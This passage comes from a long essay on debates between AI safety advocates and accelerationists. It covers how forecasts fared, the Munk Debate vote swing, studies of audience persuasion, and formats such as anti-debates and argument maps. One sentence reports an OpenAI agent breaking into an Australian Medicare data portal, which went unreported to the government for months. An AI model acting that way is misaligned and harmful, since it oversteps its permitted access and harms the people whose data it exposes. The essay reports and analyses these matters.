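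Shapira replied to Pope that human ratings will stop working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, giving the hypothetical example of an AI asking someone to approve a string of DNA. People already make mistakes when they grade AI's work. Answer keys for AI tests contain errors, and training a model on those keys would teach it to repeat the errors. People can usually find such errors by rechecking, but that becomes harder once nobody can do the work without the AI.

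Pope's best forecast was that by 2028 AI would know all the useful software libraries and write code in any language quickly and cheaply. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team. Contest problems are more clearly defined than commercial software work, but Pope gave AI until 2028. He also doubted that reasoning could take an AI far beyond its training data. AI's proofs of major theorems are some evidence against this, although a new proof can be a combination of known methods.

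### How much research does AI do?

Safety advocates predicted in 2023 that AI would start to improve AI, and it has. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's work.

Whether this feedback runs away is a separate question. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks that need people, and those may be the hardest to automate.

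Choosing which experiments to run may be one such task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Its lead is recent, since this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result is evidence against expecting human judgement to keep the process slow.

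Accelerationists also counted on hardware to drive progress, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kaplan supported their view when he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But he also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had thought, so a chip shortage may slow progress less than expected.

### Why three quiet years prove little

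In the December 2023 interview, Theo Jaffee asked Shapira whether surviving 80 years with nuclear weapons showed that people overestimate such dangers. Shapira replied that with a 1% risk each year, humanity had about a 45% chance of surviving this long, so its survival hardly counts against that estimate. It does count against higher estimates, such as 5% a year, which would have made the chance of survival less than 2%.

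The same arithmetic applies to AI. Someone who expected a 4.2% risk of catastrophe each year from the end of 2023 would have put humanity's chance of surviving until the end of 2026 at 88%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only slight evidence against that estimate. The evidence is even weaker if the danger comes mainly from systems smarter than any that exist, because then both sides expected these years to be safe.

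This could become an excuse never to admit a mistake, but Shapira did say what would change his mind. He would worry much less if an AI were better than people at running a company and at solving problems generally, and still did not foom, which hasn't happened yet.

The safety advocates' central claim, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over and that nobody could correct it, remains untested, as does Hotz's hope that rival AIs would hold each other back. Verdon's claim that markets will weed out bad AI has not been clearly tested either. His broader faith in feedback depends on problems becoming known quickly, which doesn't always happen. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November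 2026). According to the prime minister, the direct effects were minor, so the delay did little harm in this case.

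## How did audiences judge the debates?

Nobody could check most of these claims during the debates, so audiences had to judge by what they heard. Votes taken before and after a debate can show whether that audience changed its mind, but not why. Comments, polls and view counts come from people who chose to watch and respond, so they show what some viewers thought but very little about the rest. A commentator's verdict is one person's opinion, and its value depends on the reasons behind it.

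### The Munk Debate

The best evidence from an audience vote comes from a debate in which nobody spoke for e/acc. On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. AFP later listed LeCun among the accelerationists, but neither he nor Mitchell was an e/acc figure. Mitchell worried that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. The vote therefore shows how the safety case fared against two scientific sceptics, and e/acc advocates such as Verdon or Andreessen might have done better or worse.

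Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system then broke down and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Support first appeared to have fallen to 61%, but the final tally was 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

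That swing is small compared with the median of six points in the 33 Munk Debates with a recorded result. It is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many people answered the email. If 500 did, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points either way. The people who answered may also have differed from those who didn't. If nobody in the hall had changed their mind, but opponents of the motion had been 14% more likely than supporters to reply, the second vote would still have come out at 64%.

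(The organisers had published a wrong result before. In 2018 they credited Steve Bannon with winning over part of a Toronto audience, and corrected this the next day to no change at all.)

### Why majorities lose ground

Bengio and Tegmark also had a handicap unrelated to their arguments, because they started with majority support. Suppose that 1,000 people vote, 666 for a motion and 334 against, and that each side then persuades 10% of the other's supporters. About 67 people leave the majority and about 33 join it, so its share falls from 66.6% to about 63.3% even though the two sides were equally persuasive.

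If a share p of the audience starts in favour and a fraction s of each camp switches, the new share is

p − s(2p − 1).

If the same share of each side switches, any majority shrinks, and larger majorities shrink faster. In Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark started with 67% of the audience, so their support would fall three points if 8.8% of each side switched. To keep their 67%, they would have had to convert opponents at twice the rate they lost supporters.

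The arithmetic doesn't show that the teams really were equally persuasive, because many combinations of switches produce the same result:

| Supporters who turned against the motion | Opponents who came to support it | Share of the whole audience that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 14% | 20% | 16% |
| 24% | 40% | 29% |

In the last two rows, Bengio and Tegmark persuade a larger share of their opponents than they lose of their own supporters, but still lose the debate. The organisers could have determined which row was correct by matching each person's two votes. Instead, Munk Debates (2023) announced six days later that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That is the smallest figure consistent with the vote, and it is correct only if nobody switched towards the motion.

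One weak piece of evidence suggests that the sceptics did argue better. Von Wendt looked at a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. Equal persuasion can't easily explain that, since half of each camp would have to switch sides to bring a 67% majority down to 50%. But the count covered only the people who happened to be on camera, and nobody knows how they had voted at the start.

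Intelligence Squared, another debate series, lets its audience vote "undecided", and the side whose share grows more wins, as *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) explains. In the debate on "Millennials don't stand a chance", one side gained 20 points and the other 5. An undecided option reduces the majority's handicap, because neither side loses anything when undecided people split evenly. The published Munk figures include no undecided group, so some people who couldn't make up their minds about AI may have picked one answer before the debate and the other after it.

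### What the Munk viewers thought

The comments on von Wendt's post are more informative about the audience's reasons. Von Wendt was open about his bias. He counted himself among the 8% who would not change their minds, and he had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thought their opponents had much weaker arguments but came across well because most people already know the argument that earlier fears about technology proved groundless. He also suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate by comparison.

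One reader thought almost the reverse, giving LeCun and Mitchell the best points and regretting that the organisers had invited Tegmark. This reader still moved towards Bengio's view, because LeCun and Mitchell had offered only arguments the reader already knew and accepted. A vote for whoever argued better would therefore have gone to LeCun and Mitchell, even though the reader's opinion had moved towards Bengio's.

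Von Wendt recorded Bengio as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the range referred to superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop of researchers. Von Wendt had followed the debate closely enough to tabulate every speaker's position, so less attentive viewers probably made worse mistakes.

Sceptics thought Tegmark debated poorly. Tim Scarfe, who would host Verdon and Leahy the following year, reviewed the debate with David Foster in *Munk Debate on AI Commentary David Foster*. They found the panellists' arguments largely speculative and thought Tegmark had given no credible account of how AI would cause extinction. A self-described doom sceptic on the effective altruism forum also thought Tegmark was poor, and was annoyed by his repeated requests for probabilities, but called Bengio the best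 debater of the four. In all, two people who disagreed with Bengio praised him, which is better evidence that he debated well than praise from allies would be.

### Verdicts on the e/acc debates

Podcasts have no live audience to poll, so most of the reactions below come from people who felt strongly enough to write about the debates.

After Verdon debated Leahy in 2024, the harshest criticism of Leahy came from LessWrong, where most readers take AI risk seriously. The viewer who posted running notes there leaned towards e/acc, so their criticism may have been partisan. But the commenter who defended Leahy's false vacuum question also agreed that Leahy had "performed very poorly". Another commenter, who wanted the safety side to succeed, disliked the combative persona Leahy had adopted in public and doubted that it would help.

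Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, was much more favourable. He took timestamped notes on the whole debate and thought it was a good discussion on fair terms. He didn't mind that Leahy had asked most of the questions, since Leahy's own views were already well known. He also credited Verdon with asking Leahy several excellent questions that lack good answers. His main complaint, a familiar one, was that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and bold ones. He was glad to have covered the debate but saw no need to do so again.

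These reviewers mostly disagreed about manners. A viewer who already knew the arguments could find Leahy rude, or find the exchange useful, without becoming more or less convinced that AI is dangerous. None of the reviewers reported changing their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe.

Reactions to Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky are similar. Miessler estimated that 90% of such debates is heated argument that doesn't clarify the issues. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* faults Yudkowsky for treating foom as something they didn't disagree about, and both men for moving past it too quickly. They then argued at length about what superhuman agents would do, after agreeing that humans can't predict it. The recording has about 200,000 views on YouTube, but that doesn't show who won, because view counts don't measure how many people were persuaded.

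Verdon's 2026 debate with Buterin is harder to score, because the two men agreed about so much that a listener could have finished the episode sympathising with both. Asking listeners before and after the episode whether a four-year delay to AI would be worthwhile would be more useful than asking them who won.

### The flags at LessOnline

In a debate that Liron Shapira recorded on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, the audience voted on when to replace each challenger (Shapira, 2026). He copied the format from *Surrounded*, a show by the video company Jubilee. Shapira defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly struggle for power. Challengers came up one at a time, and once about half the audience had raised their flags, the producer called up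 the next person.

In six of the ten turns, the producer announced that there were enough flags to end the turn, once after less than two minutes. A flag meant only that somebody wanted to move on, so a turn that ended this way wasn't necessarily a win for Shapira. The first challenger, Igor, argued that godlike AI might need more electricity than the world can supply, and didn't expect it before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon, which left them nothing to argue about, and the flags went up. Flags also ended the first turn of another challenger, Ishan, while Shapira was in the middle of a sentence. When Ishan later came back for another turn, Shapira introduced him as a crowd favourite.

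Audience members could raise flags to remove a challenger, but they couldn't remove Shapira. He told them that nobody should take the flags personally because some were probably aimed at his own replies, which is a good reason not to read them as votes on the challengers. People who agreed with every challenger might also have raised their flags to let the next one speak. The rules didn't include a poll of the audience's beliefs before or after the debate.

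The flags also didn't record the best moment of the session. A challenger called William had argued that the first aligned superintelligence would use even a month's lead to stop dangerous rivals from emerging, so the deadly struggle would never begin. Shapira replied that his third claim assumed several powerful AIs. The last challenger, Marius, objected that someone who predicts doom has to show that this assumption is likely. Shapira admitted that he hadn't thought about whether a single winner was the most likely outcome and "could go either way". A listener persuaded by Marius should have become a little less sure of Shapira's third claim, and asking the audience about that claim before and after the session could have detected the change.

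### Do arguments about AI risk change minds?

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and 13 answering questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

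People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) The drop among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The rise among newcomers is more convincing, but the study had no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. Some people may have given higher numbers because they had just spent an hour with Soares, who plainly hoped they would. The audience was also unusual. Its average was over 50% before Soares spoke, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% on a similar question.

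Soares had no opponent on stage, only a moderator who raised objections, and an earlier experiment suggests that this matters. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them an argument, and asked again. In the first round, counterarguments were listed below the argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 21 people in that round lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in 80. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

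The same kind of argument moved people slightly toward its conclusion when presented alone, but away from it when paired with a counterargument. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to convert an audience by debating, although the counterarguments came last, and a speaker in a debate could have answered them.

AI Impacts also found that these measurements are noisy. One of its eleven arguments was a decoy that presented AI's likely contribution to making music as a threat to humanity, and people rated it the third most compelling. One participant scored an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, perhaps because it mentioned experts who gave extinction about a 5% chance, well below the average participant's starting estimate of 24%.

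Noise like this should push people in both directions, so it can't easily explain why 29 people moved up and 6 moved down at Harvard, but politeness could.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is also unreliable. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people said they became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, but readers can usually guess which answer the researcher wants. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a related problem with a chatbot that tries to persuade people of AI risk and asks them to rate how far it changed their minds. Some users gave it zero because they already agreed, while a couple of AI safety researchers, who presumably agreed too, rated it positively.

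A debate that changes people's beliefs about extinction risk may not lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. To learn which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, it repeatedly showed each person four and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. The test compares messages with one another, so it can't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade anyone.

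### A study that would answer the question

Researchers already know how to run suitable experiments on other subjects. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies, one on immigration and one on schools. In each, researchers recorded people's opinions, then randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of several conversations with a chatbot that argued against those opinions.

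A study of AI debates could do the same with people who had not sought out a debate. Participants would first type in their p(doom) and say whether they would accept a five-year delay to advanced AI. The researchers would then randomly assign them to watch an hour of an accelerationist debating a safety advocate, either speaker alone, or a debate about something else. Everyone would answer the same questions immediately afterwards and again three months later. The unrelated debate would show how much people's answers drift without hearing about AI, and the solo versions would show what difference an opponent makes. The study would need several pairs of speakers, because results from one pair might only reflect how audiences feel about a particular speaker, such as Connor Leahy. A separate question about who won would show how often people think one side won but move towards the other.

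The study would need to be large. If individual changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups requires about 400 people per group, or 1,600 if the study has four groups. If a debate moves people by only 1.3 points, the study would need about 2,100 people per group.

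## Should AI safety advocates debate accelerationists?

Nobody has measured how much a debate changes minds, so safety advocates have to guess whether debating accelerationists is worthwhile, and they disagree. Some think e/acc is too small and silly to deserve an answer, and others worry about how the arguing affects their own side. Liron Shapira wants much more debate. Accelerationists face the same choice, and Verdon has chosen to debate some opponents but not others.

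### Is e/acc worth answering?

The case for ignoring e/acc is that its arguments are weak and few people hold them. One effective altruist thought effective altruism was wasting time on e/acc posters, because their arguments were unusually bad and they had no real power, but made an exception for accelerationists outside e/acc. Another had listened to e/acc's Spaces, where the regulars were told that the universe's tendency to do something doesn't make it good. They answered that fighting the universe is pointless because you'll lose. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make the outcome good.

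After watching *The AI Doc* in 2026, one safety advocate suspected that e/acc barely exists. The film's optimists said that AI could cure diseases and that technology has usually been good, which every safety advocate already believes. On this view, journalists seeking balance look for an opposition and pick e/acc because it is colourful. The real opposition may be more like an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk, finds it annoying and hasn't got round to thinking about it.

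If so, debating Verdon is poor practice for persuading that employee, because the employee has probably never heard of the Crooks fluctuation theorem. But staying silent wouldn't keep e/acc out of documentaries, since film-makers who want an optimist can still interview Verdon.

Another reply is that ignoring e/acc had already failed. The heads of Y Combinator and the software company Notion had adopted the label, and some of the people e/acc was persuading might have rejected it if they had heard a good counterargument. Two executives are weak evidence of that failure, since people who run technology companies have their own reasons to like a movement that praises such companies. By 2026 the label mattered less, but people who shared the movement's conclusions had money and access to governments. There is therefore less reason to answer e/acc itself and more reason to answer accelerationists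 in general.

### What does arguing do to the people who argue?

One safety advocate saw the safety side becoming tribal in its conflict with e/acc too, mostly on Twitter, and feared that this would damage the community's judgement and perhaps AI policy. The community had come through earlier culture wars fairly well by refusing to be provoked, but this was harder now because its members cared about the subject and about what outsiders thought of them. The advocate proposed publicly correcting bad arguments whoever made them, including those against e/acc.

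Another critic wanted alignment researchers to leave Twitter altogether, because people who read posts all day start to think in the same short, vague, status-conscious way. This is an impression, not a measurement, but Shapira, who argues there constantly, would probably agree. On the livestream *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), he called himself "overly addicted" to Twitter and joked that the show was his therapy. Someone suggested writing offline and using the platform only to publish. The critic agreed that this was less harmful because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth, although it also avoids most of the debate.

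Meeting in person may reduce hostility between the two sides. In June 2024, Manifest, a forecasting festival in Berkeley, held a debate between Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Brian Chau, who had founded a lobby group that opposes AI regulation. The organiser was unsure whether a pause or e/acc was right and wanted to hear both. He also hoped that meeting face to face would remind people that their opponents are human. But goodwill can fade quickly. Verdon and Leahy parted on good terms, and Verdon was soon saying on X that Leahy had called for violence.

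Inviting everyone can also drive some people away. Manifest's guest list included speakers whom critics accused of racism, and a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank did not attend because of them. His objection was unrelated to accelerationism, but organisers who want to hear from all sides should also consider who will stay away.

### Who changes their mind?

Shapira's experience suggests that debates rarely change the participants' minds. In 2025 he told the hosts of the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy* that his guests usually leave with the same p(doom) they arrived with. His biggest success was a guest whose p(doom) rose by five percentage points.

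Shapira said his biggest change of mind came from talking to the computer scientist David Duvenaud. He had not thought unemployment was much of a problem, but Duvenaud convinced him that people could gradually lose their economic power, and then control, even without foom. This made Shapira more worried, however, and he described the episode as closer to an interview than a debate. The episode is therefore poor evidence that debating accelerationists would change a safety advocate's mind.

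Shapira debates mainly for what he calls the "hidden audience of independents", who shift a little with each episode, though nobody has counted them. He admits that his fans and his guest's fans usually both think their side won, and compares the result to a hologram toy that shows everyone the picture they expect. A columnist at Slow Boring has mostly stopped accepting debate invitations. The columnist has rarely found a clip of someone winning a debate persuasive, and thinks debates can convince viewers that they are learning more than they are.

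Shapira and his hosts saw the public arguments about religion in the 2000s as a precedent. Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts, started out defending God and changed his mind over months rather than in a single conversation. His experience is a good argument for an ongoing programme of debates, because a survey taken as the audience leaves would miss a change that slow. It is much weaker evidence for his suggestion that debates made Americans less religious, since they were already leaving organised religion in growing numbers before the best-known atheist books came out.

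The programme was small when Shapira described it. People watched about 30,000 hours of his show a month, or roughly 15,000 full viewings of a two-hour episode, though he said the total was doubling every three months. According to the dates on Play Podcasts (2026), he released three debates in under two weeks that May, with Lumpenspace, the bodybuilder and YouTuber Mike Israetel, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI even faster.

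Shapira also thinks public argument needs a referee. When people on Twitter lose a point and change the subject, he asks them to concede it, and about one in five does. He wants guests on his show to have to say what would change their minds. He can't be a neutral referee while he is also debating, but listeners can check his judgments against the recording. For example, they can hear Lumpenspace give up the claim that no superhuman agent would have a dull, fixed goal.

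Shapira often takes guests through every step of the argument for doom, asking at each one whether they want to "get off the train". Brodski found this tiring and sensibly suggested concentrating on a guest's one or two main objections. Shapira thought that was a good point.

### Why does Verdon accept some debates?

Verdon's early reasons for debating were much like Shapira's. He wanted somebody to oppose the fear of AI, and he preferred long-form audio to tweets. A young movement also gains attention by debating better-known opponents. This helps explain why he debated Leahy and then invited Yudkowsky.

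Shapira says Verdon has refused to debate him again since their X Space in September 2023. The reason may be Verdon's complaint that safety advocates rely on science-fiction assumptions, though this is a guess. Someone who rejects those assumptions has little reason to appear on a show that takes guests through the logic step by step. Verdon did debate Buterin in 2026.

Accelerationists also need debates less than safety advocates do. AI companies are already building quickly, so accelerationists get much of what they want even if nobody changes their mind. Anyone who wants a treaty has to persuade a lot of people first. Andreessen has the least to gain, because he already has a huge audience. Shapira complains that Andreessen poses as an enlightened thinker while blocking people who disagree with him.

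### The $10,000 debate

In spring 2026 an anonymous X account with a long string of letters and digits for a name offered Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate. The challenger, whom the debate's host, Shapira, calls 47F, described himself as the director of an AI lab. According to Shapira, Yudkowsky wanted people to have a way to show they were serious about debating him, and thought $10,000 was a good threshold. The money went into escrow, and Yudkowsky only had to turn up to receive it.

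47F began by announcing that he forfeited, then spent much of the next 50 minutes arguing that Yudkowsky's rhetoric could get AI researchers killed and demanding that he disavow violence, which Yudkowsky did several times. A commenter on *yudkowsky is not a serious researcher*, by the blogger defenderofthebasic, reports that 47F said he had arranged the payment hoping commercial disparagement law would restrict what Yudkowsky could say.

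47F made no real case for speeding up AI, but he did argue that nobody can make confident predictions about an unpredictable future. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows which lottery numbers will win, yet anyone can confidently predict that a particular ticket will lose. The comparison works only if futures in which people survive superintelligence are as rare as winning tickets, which accelerationists deny.

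Some people on Yudkowsky's side wished he had refused to debate. In *please be serious*, a writer who also believes AI could end humanity says that well-known people protect their reputations by choosing carefully whom they meet in public. The writer also objected to Yudkowsky's steampunk outfit and begged him to stop making public appearances. The post cites a poll on a Sam Harris subreddit in which 300 of 571 people said nobody should take Yudkowsky seriously, but the poll came before the debate, so it can't show that the debate hurt him. One reader agreed with the writer because Yudkowsky had done badly on Ezra Klein's podcast. That podcast is a respectable venue, so choosing better opponents may not be enough. Yudkowsky apparently didn't regret the debate, since Shapira's (2026) post-mortem episode has a chapter called "Yud Wants Round 2".

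The main problem was the terms, which paid for Yudkowsky's attendance but didn't require either man to address a question. FLF's *lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study* describes a debate in early 2024 that used money better. Saar Wilf, the founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller argued about the origin of Covid before judges, with $100,000 at stake. The money depended on the judges' verdict, so both men had a reason to present evidence. Miller won. Judges couldn't settle whether AI will kill everyone, but they could rule on a narrower question, such as whether AI research speeds up enough to outpace its growing difficulty.

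### Debates without a winner

Several people have tried to design debates that put understanding the other side ahead of beating it. In *Better debates*, the blogger tsvibt (2023) proposed dropping the sides, the vote and the fixed motion. Each speaker would paraphrase what the other had said until the other was satisfied. They would then think aloud together, treating a disagreement as a sign that someone's picture of the world is wrong or incomplete. tsvibt expected this to take repeated experiments, starting with very concrete topics.

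The podcaster Liv Boeree tried something similar, which she calls an "anti-debate". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon, and Dean Ball, a policy writer wary of early regulation, discussed whether government should step in or leave advanced AI to the market and technology executives. They began with an ordinary debate, then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for solutions neither had proposed.

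Ball is not an e/acc figure, but Verdon and Leahy would also have benefited from having to attack their own cases. Verdon would have had to say what event could show that the time for AI policy had come, and Leahy would have had to explain why acting later would be too late. The exercise is unlikely to produce agreement, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants summarised each other's views for eight weeks and still hardly changed their minds.

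Nathan Young's *Debate experiments* starts from the theory that debaters can't admit mistakes because they are protecting their status. At The Curve, a conference, he moderated two debates firmly and gave each speaker blocks of time to control. Kokotajlo debated Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who thinks AI will change society slowly, and Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young thought both debates were all right but not great. They took a long time to reach the important points, and he recalls Ball and Weil saying they had not really understood each other's positions beforehand.

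He then tried giving the status to someone other than the debaters. At LessOnline, he ran ten-minute "courtly" debates in which a king or queen chose the topic, two knights argued and a fool asked questions. He thought the knights worried less about their own positions. He had more success with a panel on the future of the Democratic Party, where Oliver Habryka, a respected figure, was the only questioner. The panel didn't answer audience questions that didn't interest Habryka, and everyone sat in silence when he wanted to think.

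Young concluded that a good investigator matters most, and named Dwarkesh Patel as an example. His evidence is only his own impression of a few events, and he didn't test what anyone had learned. But the e/acc debates fit his theory fairly well. Patel exposed a gap in Hotz's argument by asking what AIs would do after using up Jupiter. Tim Scarfe rarely intervened in the debate between Verdon and Leahy, who took an hour to reach AI. defenderofthebasic recommends having a beginner you trust ask the questions instead, because experts arguing in good faith should be able to explain themselves to a beginner, while those who rely on their authority will struggle.

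Writing points on a whiteboard during a debate might help. One experienced moderator says this lets people leave a point for later without losing it, and makes both sides agree on a summary. It also shows how large the disagreement is, so conceding one point feels less like surrender. Hotz and Yudkowsky kept arguing about whether they had agreed there would be no foom, and a note on a whiteboard could have prevented that argument.

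### Can anyone map an argument?

Argument maps are a much more ambitious version of the whiteboard. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Scott Alexander explains why he always refuses to fund such projects. A map links premises to conclusions so that people can find the false premise or the bad step. But people can't evaluate a premise such as "lockdowns hurt the economy" until someone says how much, compared with what, and how to weigh the harm against lives saved. Alexander also thinks few people want a better way to argue online, because most only want to attack an opponent quickly.

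His best example comes from a panel he once sat on about why people disagree over AI risk. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people trust the theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither group has a fact wrong or commits a fallacy, so there would be no error to mark on a map.

Jamie Joyce replied to Alexander in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, on behalf of the Society Library, which mapped the debate between Verdon and Leahy. Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style, for fun. Joyce agreed that maps won't end fights on Twitter, but said they are meant for everyone else, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. A trial transcript is more useful to an appeal court than to the lawyers who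 argued the case. Joyce also said that good maps have more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so the complications Alexander lists can all be mapped.

Argument maps can cover a dispute in detail, but they take a lot of work to build. The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours, or roughly 80 minutes per item, and the organisation stopped when the grant ran out. Joyce says AI now helps it build maps ten times as large. OpenAI's policy team and a senator are among those who have asked for its help. These requests show that people want such maps, but not that the maps improve their decisions.

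Joyce concedes that people usually disagree because they trust some kinds of evidence more than others, which was Alexander's point about AI. A reader of Joyce's reply suggested letting people put their own probabilities on the premises and see how the conclusions change. Suppose a conclusion needs three premises, and someone gives them probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 36%. Someone who agrees on the first two premises but gives the third 90% gets 65%. The map would show these two people which premise to discuss, though not which of them was right.

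### When is a debate worth accepting?

Whether safety advocates should debate an accelerationist depends heavily on how many people the accelerationist already reaches. Suppose an accelerationist speaking alone would reach 10,000 undecided people and persuade 10% of them, or 1,000. A debate might bring a larger audience, but a good safety advocate might cut the share persuaded to 3%.

| Audience, compared with speaking alone | Undecided listeners | Persuaded by the accelerationist |
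|---|---|---|
| The same | 10,000 | 300 |
| Twice as large | 20,000 | 600 |
| Ten times as large | 100,000 | 3,000 |

With these numbers, the accelerationist loses supporters by debating unless the debate makes their audience more than 3.3 times as large. This test is cautious because it leaves out the people the safety advocate would win over. It favours ignoring an obscure account that would reach far more people by debating Yudkowsky, and debating someone like Andreessen, who already has a huge audience. However, opponents like Andreessen also have the least reason to accept.

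Safety advocates should choose a debate's subject based on their opponent's views. Andreessen thinks AI will be good for people, so a debate about whether it is dangerous addresses what he believes. Lumpenspace doesn't mind machines replacing people, and listeners would learn more from five minutes on that view than from an hour on microscopic robots.

Not every safety advocate has to debate. Researchers who become reactive when arguing on X can stop without harming anyone's case. Campaigners who need votes have more reason to take part, because otherwise undecided voters will hear only the other side. Advocates who accept a debate should agree on the exact question beforehand and find a questioner who knows the subject. If the opponent refuses, separate interviews with someone like Patel would probably teach listeners more.
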